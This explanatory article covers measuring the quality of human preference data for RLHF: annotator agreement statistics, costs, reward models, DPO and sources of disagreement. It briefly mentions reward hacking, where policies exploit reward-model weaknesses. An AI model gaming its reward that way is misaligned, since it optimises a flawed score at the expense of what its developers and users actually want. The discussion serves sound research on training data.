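# Measuring the quality of human preference data: annotator agreement, throughput and cost, and the performance of the trained model

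## What preference data are used for and what their quality can mean

Human preference data are records of people's choices between responses from an AI model. Each record, called a preference pair, contains a prompt, two responses, and a label marking the response an annotator preferred. The annotator may be a crowdworker, a trained contractor, or a specialist such as a programmer or doctor. Developers buy these pairs in large numbers and use them to train language models to give responses people prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

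Buyers judge preference data by whether annotators agree with one another, how fast and cheaply they work, and whether a model trained on the labels performs well on tests it has not seen. A good result on one measure does not guarantee a good result on the others. For example, a team can work quickly and agree almost perfectly but still deliver labels that make the model worse.

### From one comparison to a trained model

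Developers ask annotators to compare responses because judging is easier than writing. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, points out that qualities like tone and harmlessness seldom have a single correct answer that an annotator could write down. Its running example is a real pair of responses from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One response, from the older model Flan-T5-XXL, is just "Jacob Zuma". The other, from GPT-4, names Cyril Ramaphosa, then adds that political positions change and that the reader should check a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's response.

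Zuma left office in 2018, so the choice was sound. But the responses also differ in length, tone and caution, and the label doesn't show which difference led to the choice. The label is also only relative. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook that shares its title with the survey, that the chosen response need not be correct, only better than the alternative, and that a model can learn from a pair of wrong answers. Some annotators record how strongly they prefer a response (Anthropic's early interface had an eight-point scale with no option for a tie), but developers usually reduce this to a plain choice before training.

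By this stage the developer has normally fine-tuned the language model on example answers, so that it follows instructions. The next step is the reward model. This is typically a language model whose final layer the developer has replaced with one that outputs a single number, the score r of a response. The Bradley-Terry model, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons, links scores to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

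Suppose the reward model gives the Ramaphosa response 2.4 and the Zuma response 1.4. The gap is 1, and 1 / (1 + e^−1) = 0.73, so the model predicts that an annotator will prefer the Ramaphosa response 73% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding 10 to both scores does not change the prediction, because the formula uses only the difference between them.

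Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' labels more probable. The loss for each pair is −log P, where P is the probability the model assigned to the observed label. With a score gap of 1, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose Ramaphosa and 1.31 if the annotator clicked the wrong button. Each label pushes the two scores apart or together with a strength of 1 − P, which is 0.27 for the correct label and 0.73 for the mistaken one, so one mistake on this pair cancels almost three correct labels.

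The last step trains the policy, the language model that will talk to users. The policy writes fresh responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely. The quantity to maximise is

average score − τ × (divergence from the starting model)

where the divergence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty the policy can drift into responses that the reward model overrates, a failure that researchers call reward hacking. The South African pair itself plays no part at this stage. Its only influence on the policy is the small change it made to the reward model's scores.

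### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy on the pairs themselves and needs no separate reward model. It rests on a piece of algebra that Liu and colleagues set out in full. Write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives to response y, and π₀(y) for the probability under the starting model. The policy that maximises the quantity above has a known form:

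π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/τ) / Z

Here Z is a constant that makes the probabilities for one prompt add up to 1. Solving for the score gives

r(y) = τ × log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + τ × log Z

Z is awkward to compute, since it sums over every possible response. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, and Bradley-Terry uses nothing except that difference. The policy's own probabilities can then stand in for the scores. With A as the preferred response, and β as the usual name for τ in this setting, the loss on a pair is −log P, where

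P = 1 / (1 + e^−g) and g = β × [log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B))]

If β = 0.1 and the policy has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B, the bracket is 1.39 and the implied gap g is 0.14, which corresponds to a 53% chance that A is preferred. A gap of 1 requires a bracket of 10, or a 22,000-fold change in the odds between the two responses. If all of that change fell on a single response of 200 tokens (the word fragments that a model produces one by one), it would average only about 5% per token.

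DPO is simpler to run, but Liu and colleagues see an advantage in explicit reward models when pairs are scarce or the assumptions behind Bradley-Terry fit badly. A buyer that uses only DPO also has no separate reward model to test on unseen pairs, so it must either compute the scores implied by the policy or train a reward model just for this test.

### Where developers still use human labels

Human choices were once the only workable source of this kind of feedback, but there are now three alternatives. A language model can do the choosing. A grader, usually another language model, can mark a response against a rubric, which is a list of written criteria for the prompt. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the answer or run the code. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) rates automatic checks as cheaper and less subjective where they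 apply, and finds rubrics most useful for things like partial credit and the quality of an explanation. Reinforcement learning on checked or rubric-graded tasks is now a standard stage of training, according to *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026). Human expertise is still used there to build the tasks, and the paper's experiments use five sets that experts built for the data company Surge AI.

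The chipmaker NVIDIA has published unusually detailed accounts of where its model training still uses human preferences. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model trained first with reinforcement learning across 21 environments, from mathematics to safety, and later in a separate RLHF stage to improve the general quality of interaction. The reward model used in both stages was trained on three sources of human preferences: NVIDIA's public HelpSteer3 dataset, votes from LMArena (a website where visitors choose between the answers of two unnamed models), and newly collected preferences. The recipe in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the two public sources, HelpSteer3 and LMArena, plus synthetic safety data.

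The reward model remains important as policies improve. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that larger and more capable policies exploited the reward model's weaknesses more often, so NVIDIA used a larger reward model and more training data. It also mixed RLHF data into the training for instruction following and factual accuracy, to keep the policy from overfitting to those narrow tasks. For the later *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA ran RLHF and training with automatic checkers together, sending each sample to either a checker or a reward model.

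This is one company's practice, and its competitors disclose less. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference labels in the latest models is unknown, although leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Lambert estimates that a human label costs $1 to more than $10 and an AI label less than one cent. In *Lecture 7* of an accompanying course, Lambert describes research in which the best mixture sent the hard pairs to people and most of the rest to AI. Where developers work this way, annotators see more close pairs, on which even careful people disagree, so agreement may be lower than in an older dataset even if the annotators are no worse.

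### Four measurements, in order of arrival

In a contract like the one Lambert describes, worth about $500,000 with weekly deliveries over six weeks, the buyer can track time and cost from the first delivery by calculating the number of usable labels per hour worked and per dollar spent. This takes only some bookkeeping.

To measure agreement, at least two people must judge the same pair. If 1,000 pairs out of 10,000 go to three annotators instead of one, the buyer pays for 2,000 additional labels, or $2,000 to $20,000 at the prices above. Agreement can be calculated with the same weekly batch, and coefficients such as Cohen's kappa correct it for chance. Researchers often skip this step or don't report it. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review that found no agreement statistics in the methods sections of most major RLHF papers.

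To measure held-out accuracy, the developer sets aside perhaps a tenth of the preference pairs, trains a reward model on the rest, and counts how often the model gives the higher score to the response that people preferred. This requires no new labels and only one fairly short training run, usually a matter of hours for a mid-sized model. However, a single weekly batch may be too small to train on.

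Downstream performance, the quality of the finished policy, comes last and costs the most to measure. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, call the full test "prohibitively expensive". To compare nine reward models, they generated 128,000 responses, trained nine policies with DPO, and put the policies on LMArena, then named Chatbot Arena, where it took six days to gather 12,190 human votes. Cost kept them from testing more than nine. Their experiment was also a light version of the full test, with a base model of only 8 billion parameters and no PPO.

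The order matters because the buyer keeps spending before knowing whether the data help. Lambert says a buyer hopes to see the data improving the model by week four or five. If deliveries are even, the buyer has spent about $330,000 of the $500,000 on labels by the end of week four. Buyers often discard much of the early batches for poor quality, and a team new to the work may see no improvement before the contract ends.

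Cheap early measurements of preference data may not predict how well the trained policy performs. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, calls reward model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", because developers train the reward model to predict choices, but their goal is a good policy. Annotator agreement is an even less direct measure, because it involves no model. Early measurements can still be informative. In the experiment by Frick and colleagues, accuracy on human preferences was the best predictor of how the nine policies ranked.

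### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same answer, and valid if it captures what it is supposed to capture. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms too high is reliable but not valid. Agreement between annotators is evidence that their labels are reliable, but it does not establish that they are valid. The same is true of self-consistency, the rate at which one annotator gives the same label when shown the same pair again.

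*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to the word "helpful". One annotator may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive. Each can be consistent from week to week while answering a different question, so asking them again will not expose the problem. The remedy is to write a clearer instruction or find out how annotators read the existing one.

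Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that some labels express no preference at all. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that their answers change when they are asked again. In experiments on PRISM and PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. These effects are large, but they concern ratings of harm, where opinions are less settled than in a choice between a good answer and a plainly bad one. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such choices probably rest on stable preferences. The reversals also do not prove that the remaining labels are more valid, since removing annotators changes whose views make up the majority.

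Inconsistency is not always a defect. Someone who picks A over B three times out of four may have a weak but real preference for A, which the Bradley-Terry model represents as a score gap of about 1.1.

Shared bias is harder to detect than noise. If ten annotators always prefer the longer response, whatever it contains, they agree perfectly and work quickly because they hardly need to read. A reward model trained on their labels learns to score length, and it does very well on the held-out pairs because the same ten people labelled those too. These three measurements all look good, even though the policy trained with that reward model writes overlong responses. The fourth measurement, human votes on the finished policy, may not reveal the fault either if the voters share the preference for length.

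This difficulty is greater with AI labels. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are "high-noise and low-bias", while synthetic data are low-noise and high-bias. This is more folklore than a finding, but if it holds, a buyer who compared the two only on consistency would always choose the AI labels and get their systematic errors too.

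## How to measure agreement between annotators

Calculating agreement takes minutes once several people have labelled the same preference pairs. The result depends heavily on choices made beforehand, such as which pairs to give to more than one annotator and what counts as a match.

### Collecting the repeated labels

The pairs that go to several annotators should be a random sample of the dataset. If a project manager repeats only the pairs that looked doubtful, the measured agreement applies only to those pairs. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gave most comparisons to a single annotator but drew 10–20% of each annotator's questions from a shared pool. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) sent 5% of its queries to five people each. Annotators should work independently, without knowing which pairs other people will also see.

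Some projects buy extra labels when the first annotators disagree. This helps to settle the label, but it also makes hard pairs count for more than easy ones if an analyst pools all the labels. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) collected judgments this way on how AI agents handle private information, and gave each item equal weight when calculating agreement.

The order of the two responses should be randomized separately for each annotator. If two annotators always click the response on the left without reading, they will agree on every pair when they see the same order. With separate shuffles, they will agree on about half, as expected by chance. The record must then show which response the annotator chose, not just its side of the screen. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) took both precautions when six volunteers compared 120 pairs of answers.

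The order of responses seems to affect people less than it affects AI judges. In the randomised data behind *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people chose the second response almost exactly half the time, while all three AI judges favoured it, one in more than 60% of cases. However, in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Wang, Bukharin and colleagues found that annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. They could not tell whether the order had swayed people or stronger models had written more of the second responses, a doubt that randomising the order removes.

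### Deciding how to count ties

Suppose two annotators label 100 pairs and may call any pair a tie. They choose the same response on 60 pairs and both call a tie on 5. On 25 pairs, one annotator chooses a response and the other calls a tie. They choose different responses on the remaining 10. A strict count gives 65% agreement. Excluding every pair that either annotator called a tie gives 60 out of 70, or 86%. A soft count, which treats a tie as compatible with any answer, gives 90%.

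*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) reports a gap of this size in real data, with 59% strict agreement and 81% soft agreement on the same labels. The 81% is less impressive than it looks. A fifth of the labels were ties, so two people who labelled at random in the same proportions would reach about 68% soft agreement.

In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, 63% of the disagreements were between an annotator who chose a tie and one who picked a side. Annotators agreed well when both picked a side. Older agreement figures can hide this effect by leaving out ties. *Style Over Substance* (2023) notes that a well-known figure of about 80% agreement between AI judges and people excluded ties and inconsistent answers, and that including them lowers it to about 60%.

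A buyer can also remove the tie option, as NVIDIA did for HelpSteer2-Preference to make annotators look harder at small differences. Annotators who see no difference must then pick a response, and some of their picks will conflict. Each of these rules is defensible, but the buyer should choose one before the labels arrive and report the share of ties next to the agreement figure.

### Correcting for chance with Cohen's kappa

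Raw agreement, written p_o, is the share of pairs on which two annotators give the same label. Some of those matches would occur even if both labelled at random. Cohen's kappa, from 1960, subtracts them:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_e is the agreement expected by chance. For each label, we multiply the share of items to which the first annotator gave it by the share to which the second annotator gave it. We then add up the products. Kappa is 1 when the annotators always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often.

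With two options in shuffled order, each annotator should choose each side about half the time, so chance agreement is p_e = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. If raw agreement is 73%, kappa is (0.73 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.46. Here kappa is always twice the raw agreement minus 1, so it adds no information. It is useful for comparing tasks with different numbers of options. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, people picked the best of four responses, and the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time. Chance agreement would be 25%, so kappa is about 0.47, almost the same as for 73% agreement on pairs.

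Kappa also matters when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two annotators check 1,000 responses for harm, and each calls 900 safe and 100 harmful. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If they agree on 850 responses, raw agreement is 85%, but kappa is only (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.17. Kappa is low because most of their agreement is on the 825 responses they both call safe, and they agree on only 25 of the 100 that each calls harmful.

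Tamber and colleagues had annotators mark whether each response leaked sensitive information and whether it omitted something relevant. Raw agreement was similar, at 78.4% for leaks and 75.8% for omissions, but kappa was 0.558 for leaks and only 0.120 for omissions. Annotators marked omissions in just 16.5% of responses. Tamber and colleagues attribute the low kappa largely to this rarity, which understates how much the annotators disagreed. The paper's figures imply that when one annotator marked an omission, another did so only about 27% of the time, not far above the 16.5% expected by chance. The annotators had little basis for judging what was missing because they had not seen the records the agent worked from.

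Kappa is almost uninformative when annotators give nearly every item the same label. In a check for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for AI memory, one annotator accepted all 200 pairs and the other accepted 199. Raw agreement was 99.5%, but kappa was 0. One rejection is too few to tell whether the two would agree about bad pairs.

One alternative for unbalanced labels is prevalence-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, which sets chance agreement at 50% for a two-way label regardless of how often each label occurs. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports a PABAK of 0.853 at 92.6% raw agreement. But PABAK is just twice the raw agreement minus 1. In the harm example it would be 0.70, which hides the disagreement about harmful responses just as raw agreement does. It is better to report raw agreement, kappa, and the rate at which a second annotator confirms the rare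 label.

### More annotators, missing labels and graded answers

Cohen's kappa is for two annotators. Fleiss' kappa, from 1971, extends the idea to any fixed number of labels per pair. If n people label a pair, with a of them choosing response A and b choosing B, agreement on that pair is

P = (a(a − 1) + b(b − 1)) / (n(n − 1))

This is the share of all two-person combinations that agree. When three people split 2 to 1, one combination out of three agrees, so P = 1/3. The coefficient is then

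κ = (mean P − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

where P_e is the sum of the squared shares of each label across the whole dataset. If three annotators are unanimous on 58 pairs out of 100 and split on the other 42, the mean of P is 0.58 + 0.42/3 = 0.72. With balanced labels, kappa is 0.44.

Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible, because it measures distance between labels instead of counting matches. Braylan, Alonso and Lease (2022), in *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks*, give its general form:

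α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average distance between labels that people gave to the same item. D_e is the average distance between labels from different items, which approximates the distance expected by chance. For a plain choice, the distance is 0 if two labels match and 1 if they differ. At 73% agreement on balanced pairs, α = 1 − D_o/D_e = 1 − 0.27/0.5 = 0.46, the same as Cohen's kappa. Alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, since a pair that only one person labelled adds nothing to D_o. It is therefore the natural choice for a large workforce in which each person sees a different part of the data.

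For graded answers, the analyst chooses a distance that makes large disagreements count more than small ones. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) reports two coefficients for the same 1,200 votes on dementia-care conversations, with three raters for each of 400 pairs. Fleiss' kappa, which ignores the order of the answers, is 0.52, and an ordinal version of alpha, which uses the order, is 0.59.

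Weighted kappa also handles graded scales. It usually weights each disagreement by the square of its size. NVIDIA's recent datasets use scores from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). A disagreement between −3 and +3 then has a weight of 36, and one between −1 and +1 has a weight of 4. A disagreement between +1 and +3 also has a weight of 4, even though both annotators prefer the second response. Weighted kappa therefore measures something different from agreement on which response is better, and neither can be converted into the other. *HelpSteer2* (2024) uses weighted kappa rather than Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha because its 1,000 annotators seldom labelled the same samples, although alpha can handle that too.

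Researchers often describe these numbers using a 1977 convention that calls 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". These terms don't help much in deciding whether to accept a delivery. Braylan and colleagues note that the acceptable alpha varies greatly with the task and the distance function.

### How precise the figure is

An agreement rate from a sample is an estimate and needs an interval. For two labels per pair, the usual 95% interval is

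p_o ± 1.96 × √(p_o(1 − p_o) / n)

where n is the number of pairs. For 73% on 200 pairs, this gives 6 points either way, or about 67% to 79%. In terms of kappa, the range is 0.34 to 0.58. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many pairs, and an interval of 2 points either way takes about 1,900. A buyer who compares two weekly samples of 200 pairs should not read much into a change of less than about 9 points.

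The formula does not apply directly to Fleiss' kappa or alpha, so analysts use the bootstrap instead. They draw pairs at random from the sample, with replacement, until they have as many as in the original sample, and then recalculate the coefficient. They repeat this a thousand times or more and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Each draw must keep all the labels on a pair together, because they are not independent evidence. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.428, with an interval of 0.412 to 0.444, for 5,651 pairs of research reports, each compared by at least three experts.

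Even a narrow interval like this accounts only for which pairs were chosen, not which annotators. Lv and colleagues drew on 16 experts, and another 16 might have agreed more or less. In a small group, one person can change the result. The study of diffusion judges excluded one of its six volunteers, who agreed with the other five at 0.49, while those five agreed with one another at 0.56.

### Published agreement rates

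The most quoted figures come from three early papers and are now of historical interest. In *Learning to summarize*, labellers agreed with one another 72% of the time. The most common label of three annotators matched the researchers' own choice 77% of the time, up from 72% for a single label. Later papers sometimes mistakenly cite the 77% as an improved rate of agreement between annotators.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports that the labellers who produced its training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, who had not taken the screening test, agreed slightly more often, at 77.3%. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers, rather than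 among crowdworkers.

Recent figures range much more widely. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) asked people which of two arguments was more persuasive, and they agreed 56.0% of the time, barely more than chance. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement on 300 pairs of model responses. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.71 on 100 comparisons with a tightly defined protocol. *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a public dataset (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), has a weighted kappa of 0.890.

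| Source | Period | Whose labels, and against whose | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | 2020, history | Labellers with each other | 72% | – |
| Same | 2020, history | Most common label of three labellers with researchers | 77% | – |
| Same | 2020, history | Researchers with each other, hardest to easiest pairs | about 65% to 80% | – |
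| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | 2022, history | Training labellers with each other | 72.6% | – |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | 2022, history | Researchers with crowdworkers | about 63% | – |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | 2025 | Two students per pair, ties allowed | 59% | weighted κ 0.40 |
| *TaP* | 2025 | Annotators with each other, ties allowed | nearly 80% | – |
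| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer3-Preference | 2025 | The three most similar labels per pair, after filtering | – | weighted κ 0.890 |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | 2026 | Participants with each other, on persuasiveness | 56.0% | α 0.118 |
| Lv and colleagues | 2026 | At least three experts per pair | 71.4% | Fleiss' κ 0.428 |
| Tamber and colleagues | 2026 | Crowdworkers with each other, on overall preference | 78.1% | κ 0.606 |
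| *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* | 2026 | Three raters per pair | – | Fleiss' κ 0.52 |
| *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* | 2026 | Three annotators per comparison, ties allowed | – | Fleiss' κ 0.71 |
| *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* | 2026 | Five volunteers per pair, ties allowed | – | α 0.47 |

### Why these figures do not form a ranking

The same annotators would have very different agreement rates on different pairs, so the table is not a reliable ranking of annotation teams. If each annotator independently prefers response A with probability p, two annotators agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Under the Bradley-Terry model, they agree 50% of the time when the two responses have equal scores, 61% when the scores differ by 1, 79% when they differ by 2, and 91% when they differ by 3. A vendor could therefore raise agreement by 30 points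 by supplying pairs with a score gap of 3 instead of 1.

In the summarisation study, the researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on two summaries sampled from the same model, and about 80% when one summary came from a model and the other from a person. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) argue that agreement largely reflects the difference in quality within a pair, and that a buyer who maximises agreement may end up with pairs from which a model learns little. They compare two pairs from the same dataset, one with a vote of 11 to 11 and the other with a vote of 22 to 0. Individuals are also less consistent on close pairs. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people who answered again after three days were less likely to repeat slight preferences than strong ones.

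This makes the 71.4% from Lv and colleagues look better, because they kept only the two best reports for each question and avoided pairing a strong report with an obviously weak one. Kappa also varied by subject, from 0.348 for the arts to 0.503 for law and regulation.

Filtering has an even larger effect on the coefficient. For HelpSteer2-Preference, NVIDIA collected three to five labels per pair, and the weighted kappa of the raw labels was 0.489. Keeping the three most similar labels for each pair, and dropping the pairs where even those were far apart, raised it to 0.843. Removing pairs with an average preference near zero raised it to 0.878. Neither step involved new labelling. Selection like this can produce agreement even from random labels. If five people chose A or B by tossing a coin, at least three would always make the same choice, so the three most similar labels would agree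 100% of the time. The distortion is smaller in NVIDIA's data because the scale has more steps and the annotators do read the responses. Still, the 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference comes from a similar procedure, so it describes the filtered dataset and not how well the annotators agreed.

Agreement also depends on the instructions annotators receive. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 69.0% of the time on which response was more helpful and 66.5% on which was safer, but only 61.7% when a single question combined the two. Anthropic's crowdworkers had few instructions and largely used their own idea of helpfulness, which may partly explain the 63% agreement.

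Discussion between annotators raises agreement further. OpenAI's researchers reached about 95% agreement on comparisons they had discussed, but labels produced this way are no longer independent. Tamber and colleagues had annotators commit to an answer, then showed them an AI-written summary of the differences between the responses and let them revise. This can correct oversights, but it may also make annotators' answers more similar, since everyone labelling a pair sees the same summary.

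Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that people judge more consistently when they compare two responses than when they score each one separately, although developers often assume this. They used 720 pairs from Anthropic's data and 33 annotators from a graduate course. Each annotator did both tasks on the same material at different times, and two people labelled each item. Weighted kappa was 0.48 for single scores from 1 to 5, and 0.43 for comparisons that included how much better the preferred response was. When the researchers reduced both to a plain preference, the values were 0.38 for scores and 0.40 for comparisons.

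The two formats produced different data, though. The pairs that caused strong disagreement in each format overlapped by only 25%, and annotators gave the same preference in both formats just 60% of the time. The annotators were students with deliberately vague instructions, so a trained team might show a difference. Comparisons may also have an advantage that this test could not detect. OpenAI's 2019 study found that ratings from 1 to 10 drifted during training, as labellers adjusted to the changing quality of the responses.

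To compare two teams fairly, a buyer has to give both the same pairs, instructions and rule for ties. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) did this in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, giving 209 pairs to a group of highly trained in-house annotators and a group from the general public. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs when "same quality" was an allowed answer, and on 77% when the analysis considered only verdicts that one response was better. They preferred opposite responses on 4.5% of all pairs, so most of their disagreement was about whether one response was better at all. Because the experiment compared the groups only with each other, it does not show whether training made annotators agree more among themselves. Measuring that would require at least two separate labels per pair within each group.

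## What disagreement between annotators consists of

When two annotators agree on 73% of pairs, their disagreements on the other 27% may be mistakes, differences of opinion or guesses. The developer should handle each kind differently.

### Three ways to reach 73% agreement

Suppose every pair has one right answer, and each annotator independently gets it wrong 16% of the time. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement is

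0.84 × 0.84 + 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.73

Here the developer should buy more labels per pair and take the majority, which is right 93% of the time with three annotators and 97% with five. Clearer instructions would also help if they reduce the 16% error rate.

Now suppose nobody makes mistakes, but on every pair 84% of people prefer one response and 16% prefer the other. Two people drawn at random prefer the same response with probability 0.84 × 0.84 + 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.73, as before. This time a majority vote does harm, because it discards the preference of the 16%. The developer should keep the vote shares, which a Bradley-Terry model can represent as a score gap of about 1.7, and decide whether the trained model should follow the majority or adapt to the user.

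Finally, suppose annotators are unanimous on 46% of pairs and have no preference on the other 54%, where they toss a coin. Agreement is

0.46 + 0.54 × 0.5 = 0.73

Buying more labels for the pairs in the 54% wastes money. Five annotators choosing at random between two responses will always produce a majority, so a majority on one of these pairs isn't evidence that one response is better. The developer should record these pairs as ties and spend the budget on pairs with a clearer difference.

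With balanced labels, Cohen's kappa is 0.46 in all three situations, so the developer cannot distinguish them by kappa alone. A third annotator doesn't help, since three people would be unanimous on about 60% of pairs in every case. With five annotators, 34% of pairs would split 3 to 2 in the coin-toss situation, compared with 18% in the other two. But even a hundred labels per pair would not be enough to distinguish careless annotators from a divided population, because both produce splits of about 84 to 16. To distinguish those two, the developer would have to check the answers against an expert's or ask the same people again, since a careless annotator will often change an answer that someone with a firm preference would repeat.

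### What annotators disagree about

Real datasets mix these situations. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied why annotators disagreed in two datasets, MultiPref (10,000 pairs, four annotators per pair) and HelpSteer2 (12,000 pairs, three to five annotators per pair). They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged.

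The researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted the apparent reasons for disagreement into ten categories, grouped into four classes. A pair could have several reasons, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The prompt allows different readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
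| Style | Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False statements or broken output | 14% | 24% |

In a typical disagreement about length, annotators compared two responses to a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response had 356 words and the other 53, and either could suit some readers.

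Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than annotators' errors. The table only partly supports this, because the reasons it lists are the researchers' own interpretations of each pair. When two responses differ in length, for example, annotators may disagree because one annotator skimmed, rather than because their tastes differ. The definition of divergence also leaves out pairs with only slight preferences, where annotators are most likely to choose at random. Still, at least some of the pairs seem to have no single right answer.

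The researchers then tested whether reward models reflect these divisions. Ideally, a model would give two responses similar scores when people are split between them. One model, trained on HelpSteer2's combined scores from 1 to 5, gave the two responses scores that differed by an average of 1.57 points on pairs where annotators agreed, 1.22 where they diverged, and 0.86 where most saw a tie. Models trained on every individual label did no better at separating divided pairs from agreed ones. A small score gap predicted strong disagreement slightly worse than guessing. A policy trained with such a reward model therefore learns the majority's formatting preferences almost as strongly as it learns to avoid plainly bad answers.

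AI judges had the same problem. On MultiPref, a judge picked a winner about as often when annotators diverged (73.8% of pairs) as when they agreed (73.1%). When annotators were divided between a response that complied and one that refused, the judge chose the compliant one 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A model whose developer wants it to refuse in doubtful cases would lose points on a test scored this way for following that policy. Newer judges may behave differently.

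### Answers without a settled preference

Zhang and colleagues treat most labels as evidence of what the annotator wanted. Ghafouri and colleagues question this assumption. They describe answers with no preference behind them, which survey researchers call non-attitudes, and constructed preferences, which an annotator forms on the spot from whatever stands out. If a preference is constructed, different wording might have produced a different choice.

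Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for cases in which one person scored the same response to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases and classified them by hand as 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 cases of confusion or inattention, and 1 real but unsettled view. One annotator gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, an answer that a reader could see as balanced or evasive.

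These proportions describe only answers that changed. The 44 came from a set of 683 near-repeats, in which about 80% of the scores stayed within 15 points of each other.

In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were. The researchers picked seven pairs of similar prompts, and judged three pairs equivalent and four to differ in harm. On the equivalent pairs, the same person's two ratings were more than 30 points apart in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. On the other four pairs, annotators rated the prompt the researchers considered less harmful as more harmful, by over 15 points, in 7.9% of comparisons. Seven pairs are too few to estimate how common such inconsistency is across harmful prompts.

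Ghafouri and colleagues also measured how often each PluriHarms annotator was inconsistent, and found that the more consistent half rated content as more harmful on average. Removing inconsistent annotators therefore raised the ratings and reversed 18.6% of the majority verdicts. If inconsistency were just random noise around a shared view, the two halves should have had similar averages. But part of the difference may come from the scale, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

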